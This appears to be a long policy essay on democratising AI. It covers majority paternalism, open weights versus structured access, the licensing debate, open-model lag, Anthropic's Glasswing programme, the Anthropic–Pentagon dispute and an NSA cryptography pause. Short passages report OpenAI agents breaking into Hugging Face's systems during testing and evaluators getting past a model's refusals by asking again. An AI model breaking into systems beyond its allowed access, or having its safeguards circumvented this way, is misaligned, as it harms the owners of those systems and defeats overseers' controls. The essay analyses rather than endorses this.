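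Another possibility is to treat the company as the community that decides. Theorists judge who should have a say by asking whom a decision affects or coerces, whether the group's members share enough culture and values to listen to one another, and whether including more people would improve the result. Employees do well on most of these tests. Their company's decisions affect them, their managers can give them orders, and they often share a culture. Most outsiders are only affected, and a company can use their knowledge without giving them equal power. On this argument, the company may deny non-employees an equal say in its research, design and internal oversight, though it might still ask them to test products before launch.

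Few people will object if reformers only want outsiders to contribute opinions, but little will change. Reformers who want outsiders to have as much authority as employees need more justification than the fact that the company's products affect outsiders.

Bringing in outsiders may also distract from the weak position of employees who raise ethical concerns. Managers who ignore their own specialists are unlikely to pay more attention to outsiders. By 2023, many of the largest technology companies had called for democratising AI while making mass redundancies in their responsible-AI teams.

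Workplace democracy would give employees more power over managers. It can take the form of worker representation (as in Germany's codetermination system), works councils, or worker ownership. Under such a system, someone like Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risks it was taking, might have had a vote on those risks.

Employees may still vote for profit, particularly if they own shares. Their unanimous support might even make a reckless release seem more legitimate. Owners may also resist sharing power because they value their control and fear that a democratic workplace would be less efficient. Supporters of workplace democracy therefore need democratic governments that can make companies share power with their employees and can restrain the employees when they choose badly.

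This combination is more convincing than workplace democracy alone. Employees are well placed to notice that managers have suppressed a safety report, but they have no special right to decide how much danger people on the other side of the world should face. Similarly, people who live near a chemical plant need a law that limits its air pollution, not seats on its staff committee.

### When the majority is the paternalist

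Even if everyone agreed on who belonged to the public, a majority could still decide too much. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley contrasts two ideas of democracy. In a pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs share control of the government, but none can impose a whole way of life on the rest. In a homogenising democracy, the majority arranges society around its own values and pushes everyone else to go along.

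Masley imagines a town that votes on everything anyone wants to build. If 80% of the residents are Catholic and 10% are Muslim, the Muslims will probably not get a mosque, even if they can pay for the land.

He sees a similar danger in letting majorities decide which AI products may exist. He asks whether a product should be banned if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest are indifferent. Opinion on chatbots may be divided in a similar way. About a quarter of Americans say they use one daily, but Americans tend to think AI will make society worse.

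Masley also doubts that models would improve if they reflected majority opinion. Polling found that more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively, although Masley acknowledges that some may have confused him with Thomas Jefferson. He says a model that matched the median American would also be unsure about evolution. He would prefer communities with different outlooks to have their own powerful models.

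A majority can be oppressive without being paternalistic. A Catholic majority that blocks a mosque because it dislikes Muslims is simply intolerant, but blocking it to save Muslims from hell would meet all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism.

Voters could also be paternalistic toward chatbot users. Suppose 60 out of 100 adults vote for a law that stops chatbots from discussing weight-loss drugs, because they do not trust the other 40 with the information. The 40 lose an option against their will, supposedly for their own benefit. If companies had decided instead, the 40 might have found a chatbot that would discuss the drugs, since Lee's test showed that chatbots differ in what they refuse. A law would bind every developer. In this case, majority rule would be more paternalistic than expert rule, because it would restrict more people and be harder to escape. Majority rule can also be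 less paternalistic, since voters might allow something that cautious specialists would forbid.

Masley accepts democratic control of some aspects of AI. He thinks the public should be able to stop AI from making extremely powerful weapons easy to obtain, just as it should control whether people's neighbours can have nuclear weapons. He also accepts that voters may demand action if AI companies accumulate too much power. His position is close to Mill's distinction between harming oneself and harming others.

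The same distinction helps in assessing the claim in *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) that if a democratic decision would be to limit access to AI, it takes precedence over making AI more widely available. The claim is persuasive for a model that helps criminals break into banks, but much less so for one that tells an adult about the side effects of an appetite suppressant, unless the majority has some reason other than protecting that adult.

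A majority that wants to control other people's choices may exaggerate the harm those choices do to third parties. Masley suspects this is happening with data centres, which he believes burden their neighbours no more than other industries do. But the mosque is a poor comparison, because residents share land, water and an electricity grid with a data centre, which gives them a more direct stake in it than the Catholics have in someone else's prayers. Worship is also a basic liberty, unlike running a data centre.

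### Direct participation and democratic control

A person can reject referendums on AI and still want elected representatives to control it. Several of the objections apply only to direct participation.

| Objection | Does it count against direct participation? | Does it count against legislatures and agencies? |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates no special demand for legitimacy | Yes | Barely, since they can regulate AI as they regulate other products |
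| Existing institutions already do the job | Yes | No, it depends on them |
| Participation costs too much | Yes | Much less, since officials do the work as their job |
| The public overlooks moral problems | Yes | Partly, since politicians respond to public attention |
| Democracy does not cure injustice | Yes | Partly, since majorities elect legislatures |
| It is unclear who the public is | Yes | Yes, as far as people abroad are concerned |
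| Majorities may restrict people for their own good | Yes | Yes, unless rights protect individuals |

Himmelreich's objections therefore leave representative government mostly intact, as he intends. Under the more democratic administration he proposes instead, an elected committee might, for example, examine the NSA director's classified benchmark. This would take far fewer resources than consulting the whole country.

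The danger of majority paternalism applies to parliaments as well as referendums, but constitutional rights and independent courts can reduce it. They could let a legislature restrict models that help people attack hospitals, but prevent it from deciding which lawful questions adults may ask. These protections would also help minorities whom an algorithm treats unfairly.

The boundary problem has no such established remedy. In June 2026, an elected American administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. The people shut out included Indians, who had no vote in electing that administration.

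## Access to a model and a say over it are different things

An Indian software firm that relied on Anthropic's two models could have complained that the American government's order of June 2026 stopped it from using them, and that nobody had asked its opinion. If Anthropic had published the weights, the firm could have kept running its own copy, but it would still have had no influence over what Anthropic built next or what other people did with their copies. Giving people access to a model and giving them a say over it are both called "democratising AI", so it is easy to offer one as though it were the other.

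### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

*Democratising AI*, by Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors, distinguishes four meanings of the phrase. Seger told Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview that the paper began partly as a response to AI companies that used the phrase to mean "use our product".

- Democratising use makes AI available to more people, for example through low prices or an interface that needs no training.
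- Democratising development lets more people help to build AI. Over 1,000 volunteers worked on the language model BLOOM, which handles 46 languages.
- Democratising profits spreads the money that AI earns. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to give away a meaningful share of its profits in any year when they exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1%.
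- Democratising governance gives more people influence over whether and how AI is built, shared and used.

Use, development and profits all concern access to AI or its proceeds. Seger and colleagues would prefer to call this "accessibility", because wider access is not good in itself. An AI tool for discovering drugs mainly benefits pharmaceutical researchers, but anyone with access could use it to search for new poisons.

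Giving the public a say in AI governance can conflict with sharing AI's use, development or profits more widely. A well-informed public might vote against publishing a dangerous model, which would restrict development, or against taxing AI companies, which would leave the profits with the companies. Wider use can also help governance, because people who have tried a technology are better placed to judge proposals for regulating it. Seger told Filan that her parents started texting her questions about AI after ChatGPT came out.

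Sometimes a community gains control by limiting access. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

### What people gain when a developer publishes the weights

Open weights greatly help people use and develop models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can run such a model privately, adapt it and rely on it, because no provider can change or retire their copy. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal.

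Outsiders usually get less from an open model than the word "open" suggests. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) distinguished open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can therefore alter these models but cannot fully retrace how the developers made them.

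Publishing weights does not give anyone a say in the rules either. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains why using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedoms and powers. Someone who downloads a model is free to use it as they like but gains no power over how others use it. The farmer can diagnose a sick plant, but she cannot stop a fraudster from adapting a published model to write convincing fake letters from her bank.

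Publishing a model's weights also limits what the public can decide later. Suppose a parliament learns, a year after a release, that a model helps people design pathogens. It can still punish misuse and forbid companies to host the model, but it cannot recall the copies. It also cannot rely on the model's own safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a test in which GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks that evaluators set. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, but the institute got past the refusals by asking again.

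A public could choose to publish a model knowing that it would give up control, but the developer normally makes that choice.

### Structured access and the developer's power

Shevlane wrote when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main example of structured access. His argument for it starts from the fact that a model is both information people can copy and a tool they can use. Publishing only some of the information works poorly, because people learn either too little to use the model or enough to use it for anything. For instance, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive, but users found substitutes for the code online.

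Structured access avoids this problem by letting people use the tool while withholding the information. OpenAI, for example, allowed customers to extract keywords with GPT-3, banned spam, and decided case by case whether they could use it to generate social media posts. It could also change these rules or withdraw a capability that turned out to be dangerous. Shevlane compared structured access to laboratories that print DNA for customers but screen the orders first.

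He acknowledged the "obvious criticism" that structured access centralises power in developers, who may have a commercial interest in their decisions and answer to nobody for them. He accepted that this happens in practice, and thought the only way to share the power was to put the system under wider governance. Governments or independent bodies could set standards for who gets which capabilities, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. A shared repository could host models from many developers and apply the same rules to all of them.

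Since then the leading American companies have adopted the controls much more fully than the governance. Even the officials who reportedly began approving early users in 2026 worked from an unpublished framework.

### The licensing proposal and Howard's reply

A year after Shevlane's chapter, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed that governments oversee frontier models directly because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after release, and models spread quickly. Meta had shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them online.

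The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed enforceable safety standards and a duty on developers to report to regulators. It said governments might also require a licence to release the most dangerous models widely, and perhaps to train them, as they do for medicines and power stations. It also suggested that it might be prudent not to publish the weights of potentially dangerous models until developers could show that this was safe.

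The 24 listed authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They conceded that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse it, and that industry could capture the regulator. Their remedies included intervening against abuses of market dominance and supporting wide access to low-risk systems.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had given them feedback and was not persuaded. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that their cure could be worse than the disease:

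1. AI may become by far the most powerful technology in history. (If it does not, licensing is merely unnecessary.)
2. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen.
3. A government that insists on safe models must therefore keep the models themselves from the public and allow only narrow services, such as chatbots.
4. People with the full model will be much more powerful than people with the service, and will use it to build better models, so their lead will grow.
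5. Rich companies, governments and thieves will get full models anyway.
6. Extreme differences in power lead to violence and subjection.
7. So restricting powerful AI could itself destroy society.

He proposed trusting the public instead. He argued that most people are not malicious, and that if everyone had the best models, far more experts could look for threats and counter them. He granted that open source is "not a silver bullet".

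These premises make a reasonable case that restriction could concentrate power dangerously, which Anderljung and colleagues partly accepted. But the premises do not show that open release would be safer, since it may be dangerous in a different way. To show that it would be safer, Howard also needs to establish that publishing models spreads power and that defenders with these models can stop attackers who also have them.

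Shevlane had already questioned whether wide access spreads power. When handcuffs become widely available, the police benefit most, because they have the legal authority to arrest people. Likewise, an employee cannot simply decide to use AI surveillance software on the boss. Computing power matters as well. A company with a large data centre could run thousands of copies of a published model, while a student might struggle to run one. Open weights weaken the developer's power over its customers, but this power is only part of the imbalance Howard feared.

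Whether defenders can keep up depends more on how hard a particular attack is to defend against than on how many well-meaning people there are. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested this with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Users were still exposed even though defenders had found and repaired the flaws. Faster updates would help with browsers, but a new pathogen would be harder to defend against because developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer.

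Howard's fifth premise is also in tension with his conclusion, because if restricted models leak as easily as he says, the imbalance may not last. He answers that thieves and rich organisations would have the models while law-abiding people of ordinary means would not. This answer is coherent, but better security would weaken it.

Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. People who caused harm would be liable, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and likely targets would get better protection. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were still being tested. Howard could reply that testing is use, but rules about use would then apply inside the laboratory and start to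 resemble the development rules he opposes.

He also warned that an undemocratic licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. This objection is serious if nobody can remove the board, but weaker if an elected legislature creates the board and can abolish it. A developer who uploads a model's weights also makes a decision for everyone, and there isn't even a board involved in that decision.

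Some of the dispute is out of date. The United States still has no general licence for frontier models, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Howard thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1%. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Howard also put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which many large companies could afford. In mid-2026 the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, put the full cost in the billions. The higher figure strengthens Howard's claim that power is concentrating, but weakens his claim that anyone with resources can train their own model.

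### How far behind open models are

When Howard wrote, open models were clearly worse than closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave Meta's open Llama 2 a combined benchmark score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open DeepSeek V3 was within 1.4 points of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures in days how far open models trail closed ones. He takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. People who rely on open models therefore waited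 about two months for that level of ability. These figures leave out any time that a company kept a stronger model to itself.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from Epoch AI, while AISI tested models on short hacking tasks and on long attacks against simulated networks. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on those whose questions are private. One possible reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

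| Comparison | Source | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | Raschka, December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
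| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other developers commonly reproduced a new result within one to two years. Most of the recent gaps are well under a year, which suggests that keeping a model closed gains less time than they expected. Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that AI's powerful hacking abilities could no longer be restricted to well-meaning users. That was probably premature, because CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

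A few months can still be useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep learning to do new things. If that continues, criminals who depend on open models will stay some months behind the best-equipped defenders. The delay helps most where defenders can act within those months, as with software flaws, and much less where a defence takes years to build.

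The short gap also weakens Howard's prediction of a world divided into those with powerful AI and those without. A firm that cannot use the best closed model today can probably download something as good within a year. But a firm that is repeatedly excluded, and so always three months behind, may keep losing customers to rivals with early access. And if AI speeds up AI research as much as some forecasters expect, a three-month lead could grow, as Howard claims in his fourth premise.

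Both sides are tempted to treat the gap as important or trivial depending on the argument. A critic who says six months is too short to make anyone safer cannot easily call six months of exclusion a catastrophe. A company that calls the same delay vital for defenders should admit that it also gives its chosen partners a real advantage.

The gap may not stay short. Howard thought volunteers might train powerful models by linking their home computers, but the leading open models of 2026 came from companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Amazon. Any of them could stop publishing its weights, and the people who use its models would have no say in that either.

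### Leaving and changing the rules

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Open weights provide exit, while democratic governance would provide voice.

Exit through open weights is stronger than switching from one company's chatbot to another's, because no company or government can remotely withdraw a downloaded copy. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use, for criminals as well as everyone else. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

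Exit works best against restrictions meant for the user's own good. An adult whose chatbot will not discuss appetite suppressants can run a model that will, without persuading a company or winning a vote. This protects people from a paternalistic majority as well as a paternalistic developer. It does nothing for the customers of a bank that criminals attack with the same model. Those customers need rules that bind other people, and the rules become less effective with each person who can escape them.

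Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation loses the people most likely to make it improve. If every researcher who disliked a company's rules quietly moved to an open model, the remaining users might never hear what was wrong with the rules.

People without formal power over a company's decision can still influence it by objecting, as a case Konwinski describes shows. Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen a product's answers when users appeared to be training competing models, then reversed it after researchers objected. Konwinski's criticism was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make", rather than that they had decided badly. The criticism still applied after the reversal, because Anthropic also decided whether to act on the researchers' objections.

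Konwinski takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and does not want unconditional openness. He proposes a research commons, in which public money, philanthropy and companies would give scientists the computing power and models to do frontier research without joining a private laboratory. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez similarly propose institutions that would offer a middle option between secrecy and unrestricted release. Trusted researchers might examine a closed model's internals under secure conditions, with rules to stop the company from choosing the researchers or their topics. They compare this arrangement to patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for disclosing how their inventions work.

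These proposals would answer one of Howard's best points, that people outside the companies need proper access if they are to find and counter threats. They would also give legislators another source of technical advice. But they would mainly let more people develop AI. Konwinski asks who gets to build AI and who gets to decide, and a research commons addresses only the first question. The commons would have to decide whether to publish its most capable models, and if its directors decided alone, the public would have no more say than it has at Anthropic.

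## Withheld models and conflicts between developers and governments

Developers and the American government clashed several times in 2026 over who controls frontier models. The parties explained their positions in company announcements, official notices and court papers, so readers can examine whether each dispute involved paternalism or rule by experts, and who could have objected.

### Who could use Mythos

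On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The eleven launch partners were all based in the United States: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

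Anthropic cited security as its reason for withholding Mythos Preview. It wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Criminals with the same model could have found these flaws too, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start. It offered them free use worth up to $100 million and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

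The head start seems to have been useful. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

Anthropic chose the members. It looked for organisations whose software many other people depend on, and it let maintainers of open-source software apply. The announcement included no scoring rules and no way to appeal. Anthropic had been discussing the model with American officials, but it did not say that they had approved the list. Three of the members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also distributed the model to members through their cloud services. They were sensible choices anyway, because a flaw in any of their systems would expose a huge number of people, but an outsider could not tell how much the commercial relationship had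 influenced their selection.

In June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the government, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. The export controls then made its next version, Mythos 5, unavailable. When the government lifted them, Anthropic restored access for "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval, according to its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In October it opened three tiers of access to its strongest cyber capabilities, and security teams can apply for them.

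By the end of the year Anthropic was restricting certain uses more than the model itself. Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with safeguards that block or limit risky work. On one test of scientific research Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards made little difference to ordinary users there. OpenAI took a similar approach to its Astra model in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company would release Astra broadly although it had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and would at first limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. This approach is easier to defend than withholding a whole model, because a biology teacher can still use the model even if a hacker might misuse it.

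It does not answer Stanger's complaint that a private firm was now deciding who gets a strategic technology. Anthropic partly conceded the point at the launch by suggesting that an independent body of private and public organisations might be ideal for the work in the medium term, but six months later the company was still doing the vetting itself.

The complaint is more serious from abroad. Hospitals in a country with no organisation on the list benefit when Anthropic's partners repair Linux or a web browser, but the partners have little reason to check the software that runs that country's tax office or local banks. Criminals who later get a similar model can attack those systems. Anthropic also wrote that the model's abilities made it more important for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". A government outside that alliance could accept the case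 for protecting software and still suspect that the list helped to preserve the lead. Even foreign organisations on the list had little security, since officials they had no part in electing could cut off their access to the newest version.

Like other limits that protect third parties from hacking tools, Glasswing was not paternalistic by Dworkin's conditions. It was technocratic, at least at first, because company specialists judged the danger and executives acted on their judgement. A rejected organisation could apply again or complain to a journalist, but nobody outside the company could overturn the decision until the government became involved. The government could then also refuse the organisation but, as far as is publicly known, offered no new way to appeal.

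### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Two months before Glasswing, Anthropic refused when the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked it to relax its contract terms. The terms barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said Claude was not ready to be used safely for either purpose, according to the judge's summary in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

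In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then posted that the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk. Neither man cited any legal authority, as the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business.

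The Pentagon eventually relied on two different laws, so the dispute became two cases, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court.

| | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: the judges refuse to pause the designation |
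| Main ruling | August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She was unimpressed by the evidence the government offered to justify itself, writing in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that "the record is slim." Her ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

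The Washington judges were more deferential from the start. In April, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. In the D.C. Circuit's final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also worried that heavily restricted models might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

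The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. In its view, summarized by the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of what it said. These motives are hard to separate when a company refuses the terms because of its opinions and says so in public. One test is whether the Pentagon would have treated a company the same way if it had quietly refused identical terms for commercial reasons. Another is what each measure could achieve. Removing Claude from military systems would address the fear that it might fail in battle, but forbidding a contractor to use it for payroll would not, so punishment is a more natural explanation of the wider ban.

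On this reading, the two rulings conflict less than they first appear to. The Pentagon can stop buying a product it does not trust and keep it out of its own projects, but it cannot try to cut the seller off from everyone else. That division may not last, because on 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

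### Obstruction or conscience

The government's defenders see a company trying to overrule an elected president. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. It added that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it intends no sabotage.

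The second point deserves more sympathy than Anthropic's supporters may want to give it. It applies Pettit's complaint about masters and slaves to the military. An army that depends on Claude depends on a company that can change Claude at will, and it would be foolish to rely on the company's good character. But the Pentagon is much better placed than most customers to protect itself, because it can negotiate its own terms, pay another developer or ask Congress for a law. A small business that depends on the same model can do hardly any of this.

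AFPI is right on its first point, that elected officials should decide how a country fights, but this does not oblige every company to supply whatever they ask for. Similarly, a doctor does not have to help with an execution because a legislature has approved the death penalty. Anthropic had declined to sell to the Pentagon on certain terms, but had not ordered it to do anything. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that the company argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

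This defence depends on the number of sellers. If one of thirty developers refuses, the military can buy from another, but if only three companies can build the best models and all of them refuse, together they can veto defence policy. A joint refusal is at least conceivable, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though only in a personal capacity. The American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, retired senior officers and a group of Catholic moral theologians also filed in support of Anthropic. Only one brief supported the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

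Anthropic's two prohibitions also rest on different kinds of claim. One depends on whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, a technical question that Anthropic's engineers probably understand better than the Pentagon does. The other depends on whether a government should conduct mass surveillance of its own population, which would remain a moral and legal question even if Claude did it flawlessly. Anthropic has no special expertise on that question, but like anyone, it has the right to refuse to help with something it thinks is wrong.

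Some of Anthropic's supporters would treat the company as a check on a president who might abuse his power. It may have worked as one in this case, but it is unreliable because the contract terms protect Americans from surveillance only as long as Anthropic's executives want to keep them. The company has already dropped one important safety commitment when circumstances changed. A statute enforced by courts would protect people from government surveillance much better.

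Congress could have settled what the military may do with AI by passing a law, but its only part in this dispute was writing the 2018 act, which the two sides interpret differently. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words point to a different understanding of the threats the act addresses. If this is right, the Pentagon used a power that Congress had given it for another purpose, and its appeal to democratic authority is much weaker. The Pentagon could also have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog Notice & Comment observed, but it chose a rarely used law.

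Paternalism played little part in the dispute, because Anthropic was trying to protect people whom the military might watch or kill, and the Pentagon was trying to protect its own operations. Anthropic's refusal was partly technocratic, as far as it relied on the company's knowledge of what Claude can safely do. The Pentagon's response relied on political power, with little claim to expertise.

Anthropic contested the designation with some success, and may have more. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) noted that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and thought a rehearing likely. Americans who might come under surveillance had no similar legal recourse, but they could read the court papers and vote accordingly.

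### The NSA and code-breaking research

The NSA case involved far less open conflict, and far less is known about it. It concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments, medical records and private messages secret.

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing research on how to break cryptographic systems. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

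*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked for a pause in this research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and that Google's had more or less stopped in November, in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

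The first official announcement of the discoveries had come the day before the Times story, although the news outlet The Information had reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused work on possible breakthroughs in cryptography, according to The Jerusalem Post. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It said the discoveries posed a significant threat when combined with existing concerns about quantum computing. In a joint notice the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, because spies can collect encrypted messages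 now and read them in a few years, but a hospital manager who read both would have had trouble deciding how much to spend and how soon.

Anthropic and OpenAI responded in a joint statement on 5 December, confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and planned to move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027. They did not mention a pause, but they cited with approval an argument against one.

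The argument came from Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed cooperation between laboratories and security agencies, and agreed that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. She objected to slowing discovery itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field's health, though not an obvious one in this particular answer.)

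Her distinction is a good one, but her second reason is weaker than it looks. A discovery that requires a frontier model and a lot of computing power might well stay in a few laboratories for some months. If rivals are half a year behind, a pause could give banks and hospitals six months to replace their encryption, provided someone tells them to start.

Her first reason is stronger, particularly for the new encryption. Much of it is based on lattice mathematics, and on 30 November Anthropic had published an AI-assisted quantum attack on certain lattice schemes. Goldwasser explains that the attack would need so many computing resources that it does not threaten today's systems. Still, this would be a bad time to stop testing lattice schemes, because everyone is about to move their secrets to them. Anthropic's publication suggests that the pause, if it was in force, did not cover all such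 work.

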